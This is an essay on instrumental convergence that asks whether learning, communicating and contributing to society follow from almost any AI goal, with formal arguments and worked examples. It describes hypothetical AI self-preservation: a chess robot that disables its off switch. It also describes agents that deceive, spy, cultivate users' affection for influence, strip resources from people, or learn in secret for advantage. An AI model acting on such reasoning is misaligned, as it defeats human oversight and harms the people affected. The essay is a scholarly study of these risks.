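# Learning, communicating and contributing to society as universal instrumental goals of advanced AI

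## What makes a goal instrumental, and what would make it universal

Instrumental convergence is the hypothesis that agents with very different aims would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, because some things are useful for almost any purpose. The usual examples are survival and resources. An AI whose goal is to cure malaria and one whose goal is to cover the planet with solar panels both need electricity, and both fail if somebody switches them off. Since the late 2000s, this reasoning has been one of the main arguments for expecting danger from advanced AI, because it implies that a machine could come to resist its operators without being designed to be hostile.

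The reasoning may extend beyond survival and resources. Knowledge also helps with almost any purpose, as do the ability to exchange information with others and, in a world with many other agents, a reputation for being useful to them. If a desire to learn, to communicate and to contribute to society followed from almost any aim, people would have some reason to expect decent treatment from machines whose aims they did not choose. The strength of that reason depends on what "useful for almost any purpose" means.

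### Ends and means

A final, or terminal, goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants only because it helps to reach a final goal. One way to tell them apart is to see whether the agent still pursues the goal when it no longer serves a further end. *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* gives the example of driving to the supermarket for chocolate, which people rarely do once they know the chocolate is gone. The same activity can be a final goal for one person and an instrumental goal for another. A student who learns Portuguese only to get a job in Lisbon will stop if the job falls through, but one who learns it for pleasure will carry on.

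A machine "wants" an outcome, in the sense used here, if it picks the actions that it predicts will bring that outcome about. The word doesn't imply feeling. A system's final goal may also differ from what its makers had in mind. On the wiki of the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, "terminal value" refers only to the top level of the system's own goals, not to the purpose for which somebody built it. For example, a company may build a chess program to make money, but the program plays to win at chess.

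The chess player is also the standard AI example of an instrumental goal. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a conference talk, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) described a chess robot that resists being unplugged. The robot ranks its options by expected utility: it multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the robot will win 100 games this year if it stays on and none if its owner turns it off today, and that there is a 10 per cent chance the owner will do so. Leaving the switch alone is then worth 90 games. If disabling the switch takes time in which the robot would have won two games, disabling it is worth 98, so the robot disables it. It does this even though its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes, counts only games and not survival. If disabling the switch meant giving up 15 wins,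 it would be worth only 85 games, and the robot would leave the switch alone.

### Intelligence does not settle the goal

If the orthogonality thesis is right, even a very intelligent machine could consider chess worth a fight with its owner. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, pictured intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, with a possible agent at more or less every point. A brilliant agent could devote itself to calculating the decimals of pi or counting the grains of sand on Boracay.

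Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, bases much of his argument on a narrow definition of intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He discusses Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, since the man could still plan very well, for example by scheduling painful dental work for Tuesdays. Bostrom treats morality the same way. Even if everyone who fully understood the moral facts would act on them, a machine might plan superbly without that understanding.

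Bostrom allows some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis also concerns only which agents are possible, not which ones engineers are likely to build.

Bostrom warns against assuming that a superintelligence will have certain values, including scientific curiosity and benevolent concern for others. If the orthogonality thesis is right, intelligence doesn't guarantee either as a final goal. An agent with arbitrary final goals will learn or help others only if doing so serves those goals.

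### From useful means to convergent ones

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that AI systems would adopt certain means whatever their goals. He called these drives, defined as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". He reasoned, roughly, that a system that can alter its own software gains a great deal from a better algorithm, because the improvement helps at every later moment. A careless change to its goals would likewise do lasting damage, judged by its current goals. The system therefore has reason to study itself closely and make its goals explicit before it changes anything.

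A system that can examine its own design also has reason to make its preferences consistent. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will burn fuel driving in circles and never end up better off. Evolution and markets remove such inconsistencies only where rivals already exploit them, but the system could look for all of them in advance. Omohundro concluded that it would approach the rational agent of economics textbooks, which always maximises expected utility. Such an agent will, with odd exceptions, protect its utility function, protect itself, and gather space, time, matter and energy.

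Bostrom stated the idea more carefully as the instrumental convergence thesis. He wrote that some instrumental values raise the chance that an agent achieves its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner pull that willpower might resist. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, but nobody would say they have a drive to file one. The word is still used, and it does no harm as long as it means a default tendency rather than a feeling.

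Bostrom's formula refers to two ranges, one of final goals and one of situations. A means could serve nearly every final goal but only in unusual situations, or be useful every day but only to agents with a certain kind of goal. The formula is also weaker than the word "universal" because it refers to many agents, not all. Exceptions are easy to construct, and LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* includes two: an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible, and the weaker of two AIs with identical goals, which might destroy itself to make way for the stronger. So no instrumental goal is strictly universal, and at most one can show that the exceptions are rare or peculiar.

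The original arguments did not establish even that. *AI prediction case study 5*, an assessment of Omohundro's paper, splits his thesis into a weak claim, that a generic AI design could end up with these drives, and a strong claim, that it very likely would. It credits the paper with strong evidence for the weak claim. A chain of plausible steps from chess to theft shows that a system could develop these drives, but not how many systems would.

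The dispute continues. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) objects that the whole argument depends on contested assumptions about how thinking and motivation fit together. Others dispute particular instrumental goals. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a philosophy paper whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that an AI able to improve itself would have reason to fear more capable systems, including the one its own self-improvement would produce.

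### What the lists contain

Omohundro drew up more than one list. The earlier one comes from Omohundro (2007), in *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence*.

| List | Items |
|---|---|
| Omohundro, 2007 | Efficiency; self-preservation; acquisition of resources; creativity |
| Omohundro, 2008 talk on the drives | Self-improvement; rationality; preserving the utility function; self-protection; acquisition of resources |
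| Bostrom, 2012 | Self-preservation; goal-content integrity (keeping one's final goals unchanged); cognitive enhancement; technological perfection; acquisition of resources |

These lists include learning, but under other names. Omohundro, in his talk on the drives, counted faster learning among the improvements a system would seek in itself. Bostrom added, under cognitive enhancement, that agents will tend to value many kinds of information, at least as a means to their goals. The labels matter because learning about the world differs from improving oneself. An agent that reads a map changes its beliefs but not its design. If Salib is right, an AI may decline to build a smarter version of itself, but it would still have good reason to learn about the world.

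Omohundro defined the creativity drive as a tendency to look for new subgoals that will increase utility. In the abstract of the accompanying paper, he listed its products as concepts, algorithms, theorems, devices and processes. He said that this drive pushes "in a much more human direction than the others" and thought that music, love and poetry could arise in the same way, but in the talk he gave no argument that they would arise from most goals. As defined, creativity is closer to invention than to curiosity, and it doesn't include a wish to share the results.

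Neither Omohundro nor Bostrom lists communication or contribution to society, or treats learning, communicating and contributing as a set, though both discuss related ideas. Under self-preservation, Omohundro mentioned the value of a social order that protects property rights. He also described how a weak system can scramble its stored energy and throw away the key if a stronger system seizes the energy, which gives the stronger system a motive to trade. Bostrom discussed signalling, but as a reason for an agent to change its final goals. An agent that verifiably adopts keeping promises as a final goal can make deals that others would otherwise refuse. Omohundro's company, Self-Aware Systems (2009), later announced a talk that went further and offered a theoretical basis for stable, peaceful societies.

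Communication and contribution are probably missing from the lists because of the kind of agent the lists describe. Bostrom's clearest cases involve what he calls a singleton, a superintelligence with no serious rival, which can set policy for the whole world alone. Such an agent has little need to persuade anyone or to be well thought of. Bostrom conceded that the presence of other powerful agents complicates the analysis in ways that "we do not currently fully comprehend". He also presented his categories as places where convergent values may be found, without claiming that they were the only ones. The absence of communication and contribution is therefore only weak evidence against them, but someone still has to make the argument for including them.

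### Friendlier readings

In 2008 the blogger Roko Mijic proposed what he called universal instrumental values. He suggested that if a very large class of agents would all seek the same capabilities, we might learn something about what is right from those capabilities. He also considered going further and treating them as final goals rather than means. Mark Waser, an AI researcher, argued that cooperation belongs on the list of drives.

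Mijic's proposal met an objection that applies to any reading of convergence on which shared goals lead agents to get along. Suppose one agent wants as much suffering as possible and another wants as much pleasure as possible. Both want knowledge, energy and influence, but each would rather see the total shrink than see the other gain. Mijic replied that he had meant each agent considered in isolation. The claim survives on that reading, but we can no longer infer from it how the agents will get along.

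His critics added that getting rid of every agent with different goals also looks useful for many purposes. The reply was that war consumes a lot of resources and that agents usually have better uses for their time. That seems right, but it makes peace depend on how much a war would consume.

### Hibbard's objection

Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, objected to Omohundro's term "drives" and Bostrom's term "instrumental goals". In the standard mathematical model, an agent chooses actions that maximise the sum of its future utility, discounted over time, and has no drives or goals beyond those its utility function expresses. Hibbard considered the behaviours that Omohundro and Bostrom described to be "actions, not drives or goals", and preferred to call them "unintended instrumental actions". An agent will spy on people or lie to them only if doing so raises expected utility,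 and a utility function that ranks futures without spying and lying above the rest removes the reason to do either.

This is partly a quarrel about words. Omohundro had already said that agents follow the drives unless there is an explicit payoff for not doing so. But the point matters more for pleasant behaviour than for unpleasant behaviour. It is tempting to picture a machine with a desire to communicate as a talkative machine that likes to keep people informed. On Hibbard's account there is no such standing inclination. There is a choice, made afresh each time, among telling the truth, saying nothing and deceiving, and the agent takes whichever pays best. (A trained system need not match this model exactly, since a habit can outlast the reason for it.)

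Hibbard's list of instrumental behaviours, which he drew from human social conduct, includes understanding one's environment, cooperating, and being liked and respected. It also includes keeping secrets, misleading others and confusing them with complexity. He expected that an advanced AI would find many of these useful too, and that it would even find it useful to encourage its users to fall in love with it, because the affection of millions of people is a form of influence.

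He had seen a small version of the problem in a program he wrote in 1980 to play the board game Othello. The program learned how much weight to give various features of a position. It improved greatly once he added another feature, the number of moves open to it minus the number open to its opponent, and after that nobody in his university department could beat it. Keeping one's options open is one of the most general means to an end, and in this case it often left the human opponents with only one or two legal moves.

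A means can also stop being useful. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants only to calculate the decimals of pi, in circumstances where promoting human welfare happens to be the best way to do it. The agent behaves well while those circumstances last. Once it expects to get more decimals by destroying humanity than by cooperating, it stops cooperating, even though its final goal hasn't changed.

The same three questions apply to learning, communicating and contributing to society. How many final goals does the behaviour serve, and in how wide a range of situations? When does it stop serving them? How does it affect the other people involved? Those people may be the agent's teachers, audience and beneficiaries, or they may be left with only one option.

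## How to test whether a drive serves almost any final goal

It is hard to check whether a drive serves "a wide range" of goals without deciding how to count goals. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tested whether power is a convergent instrumental goal by proposing to draw an agent's final goals at random and work out which of two options it would then choose. The same method can help test learning, communicating and contributing, because each changes what an agent can do next.

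### An agent with random goals

Tarsney represents a situation as a decision tree in which every path ends in an outcome. The agent chooses the branch at some forks, and chance determines it at others, with fixed probabilities. A plan for the whole tree gives each outcome a probability, and Tarsney calls this set of probabilities a lottery. For example, a delivery robot that takes the motorway might have a 90 per cent chance of arriving by noon and a 10 per cent chance of sitting in traffic until evening, while the back road gets it there at three for certain. Each route gives the robot a lottery, and it can get a mixture of the two by tossing a coin to choose its route. An agent has more power, in Tarsney's sense, when it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

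The test represents an agent's final goals by giving each outcome a utility between 0 and 1. Because we are assumed to know nothing about these goals, the test draws the utilities at random under three conditions. First, the draw favours no outcome over another, so swapping the utilities of two outcomes gives an equally likely set of goals. Second, it rules out no assignment of utilities in advance. Third, it almost never produces an agent that values all outcomes equally, because such an agent would have no goals. The resulting "random agent" maximises expected utility and chooses at random when options tie.

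Convergence has three strengths. Suppose a goal ranks one situation above another, as the goal of survival ranks staying on above being switched off. The goal is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked situation as the lower one. It is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses it with probability 1. In each case, this must be true for every way of drawing goals that meets the three conditions.

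### When more options are better

Suppose there are three outcomes, A, B and C, and no agent assigns the same utility to any two of them. An agent faces two doors. One lets it choose A or B, and the other gives it only A. Half of all random agents prefer B, so they take the "A or B" door. The other half prefer A, which they can get through either door, so they toss a coin. A random agent therefore takes the "A or B" door with probability 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

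The same reasoning applies whenever one set of lotteries contains another and something more. The larger set can't be worse, because the agent can still choose anything in the smaller one, and for some agents it is better. Because the agent can mix its plans, the smaller set is convex, meaning that it contains every mixture of its lotteries. A straight line (a plane or its equivalent when there are more outcomes) therefore separates it from any extra lottery. Goals whose utilities rise across that line make the extra lottery better than everything in the smaller set. So do goals that differ from them slightly, so the chance of drawing such a goal is above zero. Some agents thus prefer the larger set, none prefers the smaller one, and the rest toss a coin, which is what strict convergence means. If A and B often tied in value, the 3/4 in the example would fall towards 1/2 but stay above it.

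Absolute convergence requires one option to give the agent a set of achievable probabilities that is larger in every direction. Suppose one door gives an equal chance of A, B and C. The second door starts with the same chances but lets the agent move one percentage point of probability from any outcome to any other. An agent that likes C best moves a point to C, and one that only wants to avoid C moves a point away from it. Every agent that cares about the outcome at all does better with the second door, so a randomly chosen agent takes it with probability 1. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power come close to this, insofar as they help with whatever the agent wants.

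The test can also handle some cases in which neither set contains the other. Suppose the agent must choose between "A or B" and "C only". It chooses "C only" only if C is its favourite of the three, which has probability 1/3, so it chooses "A or B" with probability 2/3. Relabelling C as A would make the "C only" set part of the "A or B" set, and the labels make no difference when the goals are random. A set that contains a relabelled copy of another therefore has a probability of at least 1/2 of being chosen over it.

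An agent isn't always more likely than not to choose the branch with more options, though. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between two lotteries over the same outcomes, one with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 and the other with 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. The chance of C is always 1/6, so the decision depends only on whether the agent prefers A or B. It goes up if it prefers A and down if it prefers B, and each happens half the time, even though going down offers more options.

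| How one set of lotteries compares with another | How often a random agent chooses it |
|---|---|
| Contains the other and more | More than half the time |
| Extends beyond the other in every direction | With probability 1 |
| Contains a relabelled copy of the other and more | At least half the time |
| Extends beyond a relabelled copy in every direction | More than half the time |

### Learning, messages and gifts

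Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can always ignore what it learns. For example, an agent that must bet on whether a coin under a cup shows heads or tails has an even chance of winning with either bet. If it looks first, it can win for certain, lose for certain or have any chance in between, so it will look whether it wants to win or lose. Tarsney concludes that the desire for information is convergent in the same way as the desire for power, and he notes the close relation to Good's theorem, an older result about the value of free information.

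Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* describes an odd exception, in which an agent that wants only paperclips does better by avoiding information. The agent deals with people who have predicted its behaviour without error. They have already given it 100 paperclips if they predicted that it would hand one back, and none otherwise. If the agent learns which prediction they made, it has no reason to hand one back, so they will have predicted that and given it nothing. If it stays ignorant, it may hand one back, because doing so is good evidence that it received the 100. An agent that reasons this way and cannot commit itself in advance will give up 90 paperclips to avoid finding out, and will have 9 left after handing one back. Tarsney's trees exclude such cases because the probabilities at their chance forks do not depend on what the agent will choose later.

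A more ordinary problem is that gathering information takes time and energy. Tarsney accepts that most real choices involve tradeoffs of this kind, and that agents will rarely, if ever, face options that his simplest rankings can compare. Learning therefore clearly passes his test only when it takes no time or energy.

Messages and gifts have a worse problem, because sending a message or giving a gift usually means giving something up. Suppose an agent knows where a vein of lithium lies. If it tells a mining company, they may become partners, but the agent can no longer count on having the vein to itself. If it keeps quiet, the company may sign a contract with somebody else. An agent that gives a hospital ten hours of computing time may gain a friend, but it loses those hours. In each case the agent opens some options and closes others, so neither set of lotteries contains the other and the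 test alone does not rank them.

An agent that acquires a radio can leave it switched off, so having the radio does not reduce its options unless other people change their behaviour because of it. The same is true of acquiring the skills to help someone. Random agents therefore have good reason to want the means of communicating and contributing, but this is a much weaker conclusion than that they have reason to communicate or contribute.

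Tarsney proves that no ranking of all possible situations is convergent in his sense unless we assume more about the agent's goals, so a better measure of power would not close this gap. His proof for three outcomes compares two options. The first lets the agent rule out any outcome it chooses and leaves the other two equally likely. The second lets it raise any outcome it chooses to a probability of 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the others. An agent with utilities of 1, 1 and 0 prefers the first option, which gives it an expected utility of 1 rather than 4/5. An agent with utilities of 1, 0 and 0 prefers the second, which gives it 3/5 rather than 1/2. Which option a random agent is more likely to choose therefore depends on how common each kind of agent is.

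Many decisions about helping others may be like this. Allies can help when things go wrong, so an agent that mainly wants to avoid disaster may think them worth much of its time. An agent that wants a single improbable thing may prefer to spend all its time pursuing it.

The prediction is firmer for agents with a real chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects most of them to find such power tempting, unless the downsides of seeking it are very large or they can already expect something very good without it. He thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world with many agents and no prospect of such power. This is a problem for the drives to communicate and contribute to society, because the test is most informative about agents that can get what they want alone, and those agents have the least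 need to do either.

Power in his sense doesn't have to come at anyone's expense. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would each accept any topping another suggested, so each has absolute power over the pizza. People start to lose power to one another when they want different things and won't defer.

### An agent that harvests the universe

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents an earlier model that makes stronger assumptions and leads to a grimmer conclusion. The model divides the universe into regions. At each step, the agent chooses an action for each region and decides which resources to use there. Its utility is the sum of the values it assigns to the regions' final states. A "cheap lunch" is a plan that returns all the resources it uses and produces more, as a solar farm generates more energy than it took to build.

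Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in one region. If the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it otherwise could, every optimal plan extracts resources from the region. Even if the agent cares a little about the region, it still extracts resources when the gain elsewhere exceeds the most that the region's state could matter to it.

The paper illustrates this with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit to gain one unit of energy, which scrambles the bit permanently, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. It wants 1s in the regions it cares about. If it is indifferent to a region and there are enough 0s to change elsewhere, it burns all the bits in that region, or all but one. If it cares about the region, it burns the bits or turns them into 1s, leaving at most one 0. In both cases, anyone living in the region who wanted the bits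 to stay as they were is worse off.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares intended their model partly as a reply to Waser and others who expect advanced AI to cooperate. In the model, the agent trades only while trade brings in more resources than taking them by force. But the model leaves out most of what would make the friendlier drives useful. The agent already knows how every action will turn out, so it has nothing to learn. Other agents appear only as parts of a region whose reactions it can foresee, so it has little reason to inform them or ask them anything. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that no real system could maximise utility like this. They suggest that a model of more limited agents might reveal further convergent goals, such as acquiring information about logical truths that are hard to compute.

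Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, finds the result unsurprising. He says an agent that cares nothing for people will treat them badly, just as he grinds coffee beans every morning without considering their welfare. He adds that the agent's designers presumably decide how much it cares about each region. If they give the human region a large weight, the agent will bring resources into it. This is a fair objection to reading the model as a forecast, but a large weight isn't enough. In the universe of bits, an agent that cares a great deal about a region still rewrites it to suit its own preferences, so the designers would also have to give it the right preferences for that region.

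### "More likely" and "likely"

Gallow also uses random goals but reaches a weaker conclusion than Omohundro or Bostrom. He lets the agent care about everything that happens, including which action it took, and assigns each possible world a random value, independently of the others. In any one-off decision, however elaborate, the agent is then equally likely to prefer either of two given acts. He does find that the agent tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, to keep its present desires (at least in many simple decisions) and to make choices that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive enhancement. Enhancement may even leave more to chance, since the agent doesn't know what it will choose once it is cleverer.

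The bias against chance arises because the expected value of an act with many possible results is an average over good and bad worlds, which usually lands near the middle. A predictable act depends on fewer worlds, so it is more often the best option and also more often the worst. The effect can be small. In an example with three acts, Gallow puts the chances of choosing each at about 38, 33 and 29 per cent.

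His assumptions also change the example with the doors. Getting A through the "A or B" door and getting A through the "A only" door now count as different worlds, because the agent may care which door it used. The agent therefore compares the better of two worlds with a third, and if all three values come from the same distribution, the "A or B" door wins with probability 2/3, down from 3/4. That seems too low for most agents, because one that likes A will probably like it through either door, and the probability approaches 3/4 as those two values get closer. Still, an agent may dislike sending messages or giving things away, however useful they are. Tarsney grants that such aversions would rule out absolute convergence. He thinks the weaker kinds could survive, because an agent we know nothing about is as likely to be attracted to an act as averse to it.

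An agent may be biased towards an act and still be unlikely to do it. As Gallow says, people asked for a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to say either. A bias towards having more choices is also different from a bias towards staying alive. Gallow describes an agent that can end a game safely or play Russian roulette, and that gets the same choice again each time it survives. If its goals are random, it will probably pull the trigger, because most of its possible plans begin with that first shot.

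Tarsney replies that a 50/50 chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about. That risk is a good reason for precautions, but a 50/50 chance that the agent will be helpful is a poor reason to go without them. We therefore need stronger evidence for drives that would make an AI helpful than for drives that would make it dangerous.

### From usefulness to pursuit

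Bostrom argues that because certain things would help most agents, many agents will pursue them. Thorstad separates these two claims. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He adds that for AI to be catastrophic, a much stronger claim must hold, that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Gallow makes a similar point about the downsides of pursuing something useful. Being a billionaire would help him, but he won't try to become one. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that such arguments also need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal.

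Even when a behaviour is pleasant, its usefulness doesn't show that agents will pursue it. Nearly every agent in a society would benefit from a reputation for generosity, but that doesn't mean nearly all of them will make the sacrifices needed to earn one.

Gallow also worries that the usefulness claim becomes trivial if "power" means an ability to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, since birthday candles that required giving nothing up would be just as useful. Tarsney concedes that his first results are elementary but denies that they are empty. If one situation is better than another in every direction, a random agent will also accept some small risk of a bad outcome to reach it. His results therefore concern what agents would pursue and at what risk, though only where the options can be ranked.

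*AI prediction case study 5* tests its strong version of Omohundro's thesis by looking for exceptions among people. It argues that if an AI could have any motivation a human has, humans should show the drives too, and many do not. Some even avoid learning. The Puritan John Cotton thought that wit and learning made a person fitter to act for Satan. A commenter objected that people who give up some reasoning ability for pleasure are only trading a means for an end, like someone who spends money on a trip to Tahiti. That objection doesn't cover Cotton, who seems to have thought that learning itself did harm.

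The strong version therefore needs further assumptions, such as that the AI has fairly simple goals and will sacrifice everything else to them. Even without these assumptions, *AI prediction case study 5* describes Omohundro's agent as useful as a simplified model, like supply and demand curves in economics. Engineers could explain how and why a particular design would differ from it.

### Do trained systems have random goals?

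Developers train an AI system on selected data, reward some behaviour and discard versions they dislike, so its goals are not chosen at random. Tarsney explicitly leaves open whether the goals of real systems will be anything like random, and Gallow assumes random goals only for the sake of argument.

One way to test whether a drive serves almost any final goal is to count how many ways of assigning rewards favour it. A 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues does this by shuffling an agent's rewards among the possible states. Most shuffles favour staying on over shutting down, because shutdown is a single state and staying on leads to many. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks this test fails. He gives the example of choosing between helping an old lady across the street and robbing her. Swapping the values he places on these would make him prefer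 robbery, and adding blackmail and murder to the options would multiply the shuffles that favour crime. Neither makes him more likely to commit a crime, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random.

He also proposes replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave. By the same counting argument, most agents should then prefer to go there. If we doubt that such a cosmetic change would matter to a sophisticated agent, we should doubt the original argument too.

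Trained goals can still differ from the ones developers intended. Thorstad discusses an agent that learned to open chests with keys and came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. This error was hardly random, since the learned goal was close to what training rewarded. He argues that such errors become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in more varied settings. As evidence, he reports that GPT-4o, which he calls far from the best model, refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research. An answer in a chat is weak evidence of what a system would do with the power to act, but it suggests the system has learned which answers people want.

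Real systems could be friendlier or less friendly than agents with randomly chosen goals. Developers who reward an assistant for answering questions and finishing people's work make communicating and helping more common than they would be among such agents. But they may also produce a system whose goal is the reward, or the user's approval, and which communicates or helps only to get it.

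## The desire to learn: when information is worth having

Free information passed Tarsney's test, and a theorem the statistician I. J. Good published in 1967 leads to the same conclusion without assuming which goals are likely. Good's theorem applies to every agent that maximises expected utility, whatever its goals, but only when the information is free and affects nothing except the agent's own choice.

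### Good's theorem

Good was trying to solve a puzzle about betting that the philosopher A. J. Ayer had raised ten years earlier (Torsell 2024, *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*). A gambler can estimate a horse's chance of winning using only the fact that the champion jockey is riding it, or using everything he knows about the race. On one theory of probability, both estimates are correct, because each measures how strongly a particular body of evidence supports the claim that the horse will win. The puzzle is why he should base his bet on the estimate that uses more evidence. Good's answer was that the gambler can expect to choose better that way.

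The proof concerns an agent that must choose one of several acts without knowing which of several hypotheses is true. The agent gives each hypothesis a probability and knows the utility of each act under each hypothesis. Before choosing, it may carry out a free experiment.

1. Draw a table with a row for each act and a column for each possible result of the experiment. To fill in a cell, take each hypothesis in turn and multiply three numbers: its probability, the probability of that result if it is true, and the utility of the act if it is true. Then add up the products.
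2. The cells in a row add up to the act's ordinary expected utility, because the experiment must have one of the listed results. An agent that chooses at once has to pick a whole row, and it picks the row with the highest total.
3. An agent that waits can choose a different act for each result. Once it has seen the result, its best act is the one with the highest cell in that column. Its expected utility beforehand is therefore the sum of the highest cells.
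4. The agent that waits could also choose the same act whatever the result, and it would then do exactly as well as the agent that chose at once. So waiting cannot be worse.

If f(j, k) is the cell for act j and result k, the theorem is:

Σₖ maxⱼ f(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ f(j, k)

The two sides are equal only when a single act is best for every result that might occur. The proof works for any utilities, so it applies to an agent that wants to cure malaria and to one that wants to count grains of sand.

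Others reasoned this way before Good. As Torsell shows, the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson published a closely related argument about repeated bets in 1931, and Frank Ramsey had proved a similar result in a note he never published.

The theorem is about expected value, so true information can still leave the agent worse off. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives the example of someone who thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her in any weather. Going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain, an average of 7, so she stays in. If she asks whether it's raining and learns that it isn't, going out is worth 10 on average, so she goes. If the day turns out windy, she gets 6 and would have done better not to ask. Asking was still the right decision, because it gets her 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 8 in rain,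 an average of about 9.3, compared with 8 if she doesn't ask.

### How much a signal is worth

Suppose a robot must label a crate that holds apples with probability 0.6 and pears with probability 0.4. A correct label is worth 1 and a wrong one is worth nothing. Without further information, the robot writes "apples" and has an expected utility of 0.6.

Now suppose the robot has a scanner that is right 80 per cent of the time, whichever fruit is in the crate. The probability of a correct "apples" reading is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and the probability of an incorrect one is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. For "pears", the probabilities are 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Either reading is more likely to be right than wrong, so the robot follows it and raises its expected utility from 0.6 to 0.48 + 0.32 = 0.8. The robot will therefore use the scanner if doing so uses up less than 0.2 of utility.

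If the scanner is right only 55 per cent of the time, it correctly reads "pears" with probability 0.22 and wrongly reads "pears" with probability 0.27. Apples remain the better guess even after a "pears" reading, so the robot writes "apples" whatever the reading and still expects 0.6. A "pears" reading lowers the robot's confidence in apples from 60 to about 55 per cent, but the scanner is worth nothing because no reading changes the label.

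| How often the scanner is right | Chance of apples after a "pears" reading | Chance of a correct label | Value of the scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 55% | 0.60 | 0 |
| 70% | 39% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 27% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 | 0.40 |

In this example a scanner is worth something only if it is right more than 60 per cent of the time, or less than 40 per cent. (A robot that knows its scanner is usually wrong can write the opposite of what it reads.)

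Weak readings can still be valuable in combination. One or two independent readings from the 55 per cent scanner are worth nothing, because even after two "pears" readings, apples remain very slightly more likely. Three "pears" readings would make pears more likely, so a set of three readings is worth about 0.012.

The theorem thus supports a desire for information that could change a decision, but not a desire for knowledge in general. Even then, the improvement the information is likely to bring must outweigh what the agent gives up to get it. Bostrom notes that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. He also gives the example of the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself for life and then digests part of its own brain.

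A modest goal doesn't necessarily limit the desire to learn, though. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could keep checking the count and acquiring resources for further tests, because each test slightly reduces the chance of a mistake. It would stop only when the drawbacks of another test outweighed the benefit or when it had something better to do.

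### When free information does harm

The most common reason to remain ignorant is that learning takes resources. Good's reasoning can easily account for this by subtracting the value of those resources from the benefit of learning. The harder cases are those where the agent is better off without the information even though getting it takes no resources. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, calls Good's conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the error in the proof's assumptions.

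One assumption of the proof is that the agent doesn't mind knowing the information. Someone halfway through a detective novel may not want to know who did it, and an AI could also have a final goal that requires it not to know certain facts.

The agent must also interpret its evidence correctly. Pettigrew gives a numerical example that we can picture as a pointer at one of four positions around a dial, each equally likely. The agent can bet that the position is odd or that it is even. Either bet wins 4 or loses 6, so it declines both. Then it looks through a sensor that rules out only the position opposite the true one. If the pointer is at 2, the agent learns that the pointer is at 1, 2 or 3. Two of these are odd, so it bets on odd and loses. The same thing happens at every position, so an agent that expects to misread its evidence has a reason not to look. An agent that understood the sensor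 would realise that the pointer is always at the middle of the three positions, and it would win every time.

Pettigrew adds that the theorem fails for agents that follow evidential decision theory, judging an act partly by what choosing it would reveal about the world. Gallow's agent, which gives up 90 paperclips to avoid learning what other people predicted, reasons this way.

For a machine that lives among people, the most important exceptions arise when other people know what it knows. In 1971 the economist Jack Hirshleifer showed that public information can destroy insurance. Suppose hail will ruin the crop of one of two farmers, each equally likely to be hit. A crop sells for 100. Both farmers dislike risk, so let the utility of an income be its square root. An even chance of 100 or nothing then has an expected utility of 5, while a certain 50 has a utility of about 7.1, so they agree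 to share whatever they harvest. But if a reliable forecast of which farm will be hit is published before they sign, the farmer whose crop is safe will refuse to share. Both therefore hope nobody publishes a forecast, even a free one. Good's theorem doesn't apply here because the forecast changes which deals are available.

If only one farmer sees the forecast and her neighbour doesn't suspect it, she can sign when the hail is coming to her farm and refuse when it isn't. This raises her expected utility to about 8.5 and lowers her neighbour's to about 3.5, so an agent in her position has reason to learn in secret.

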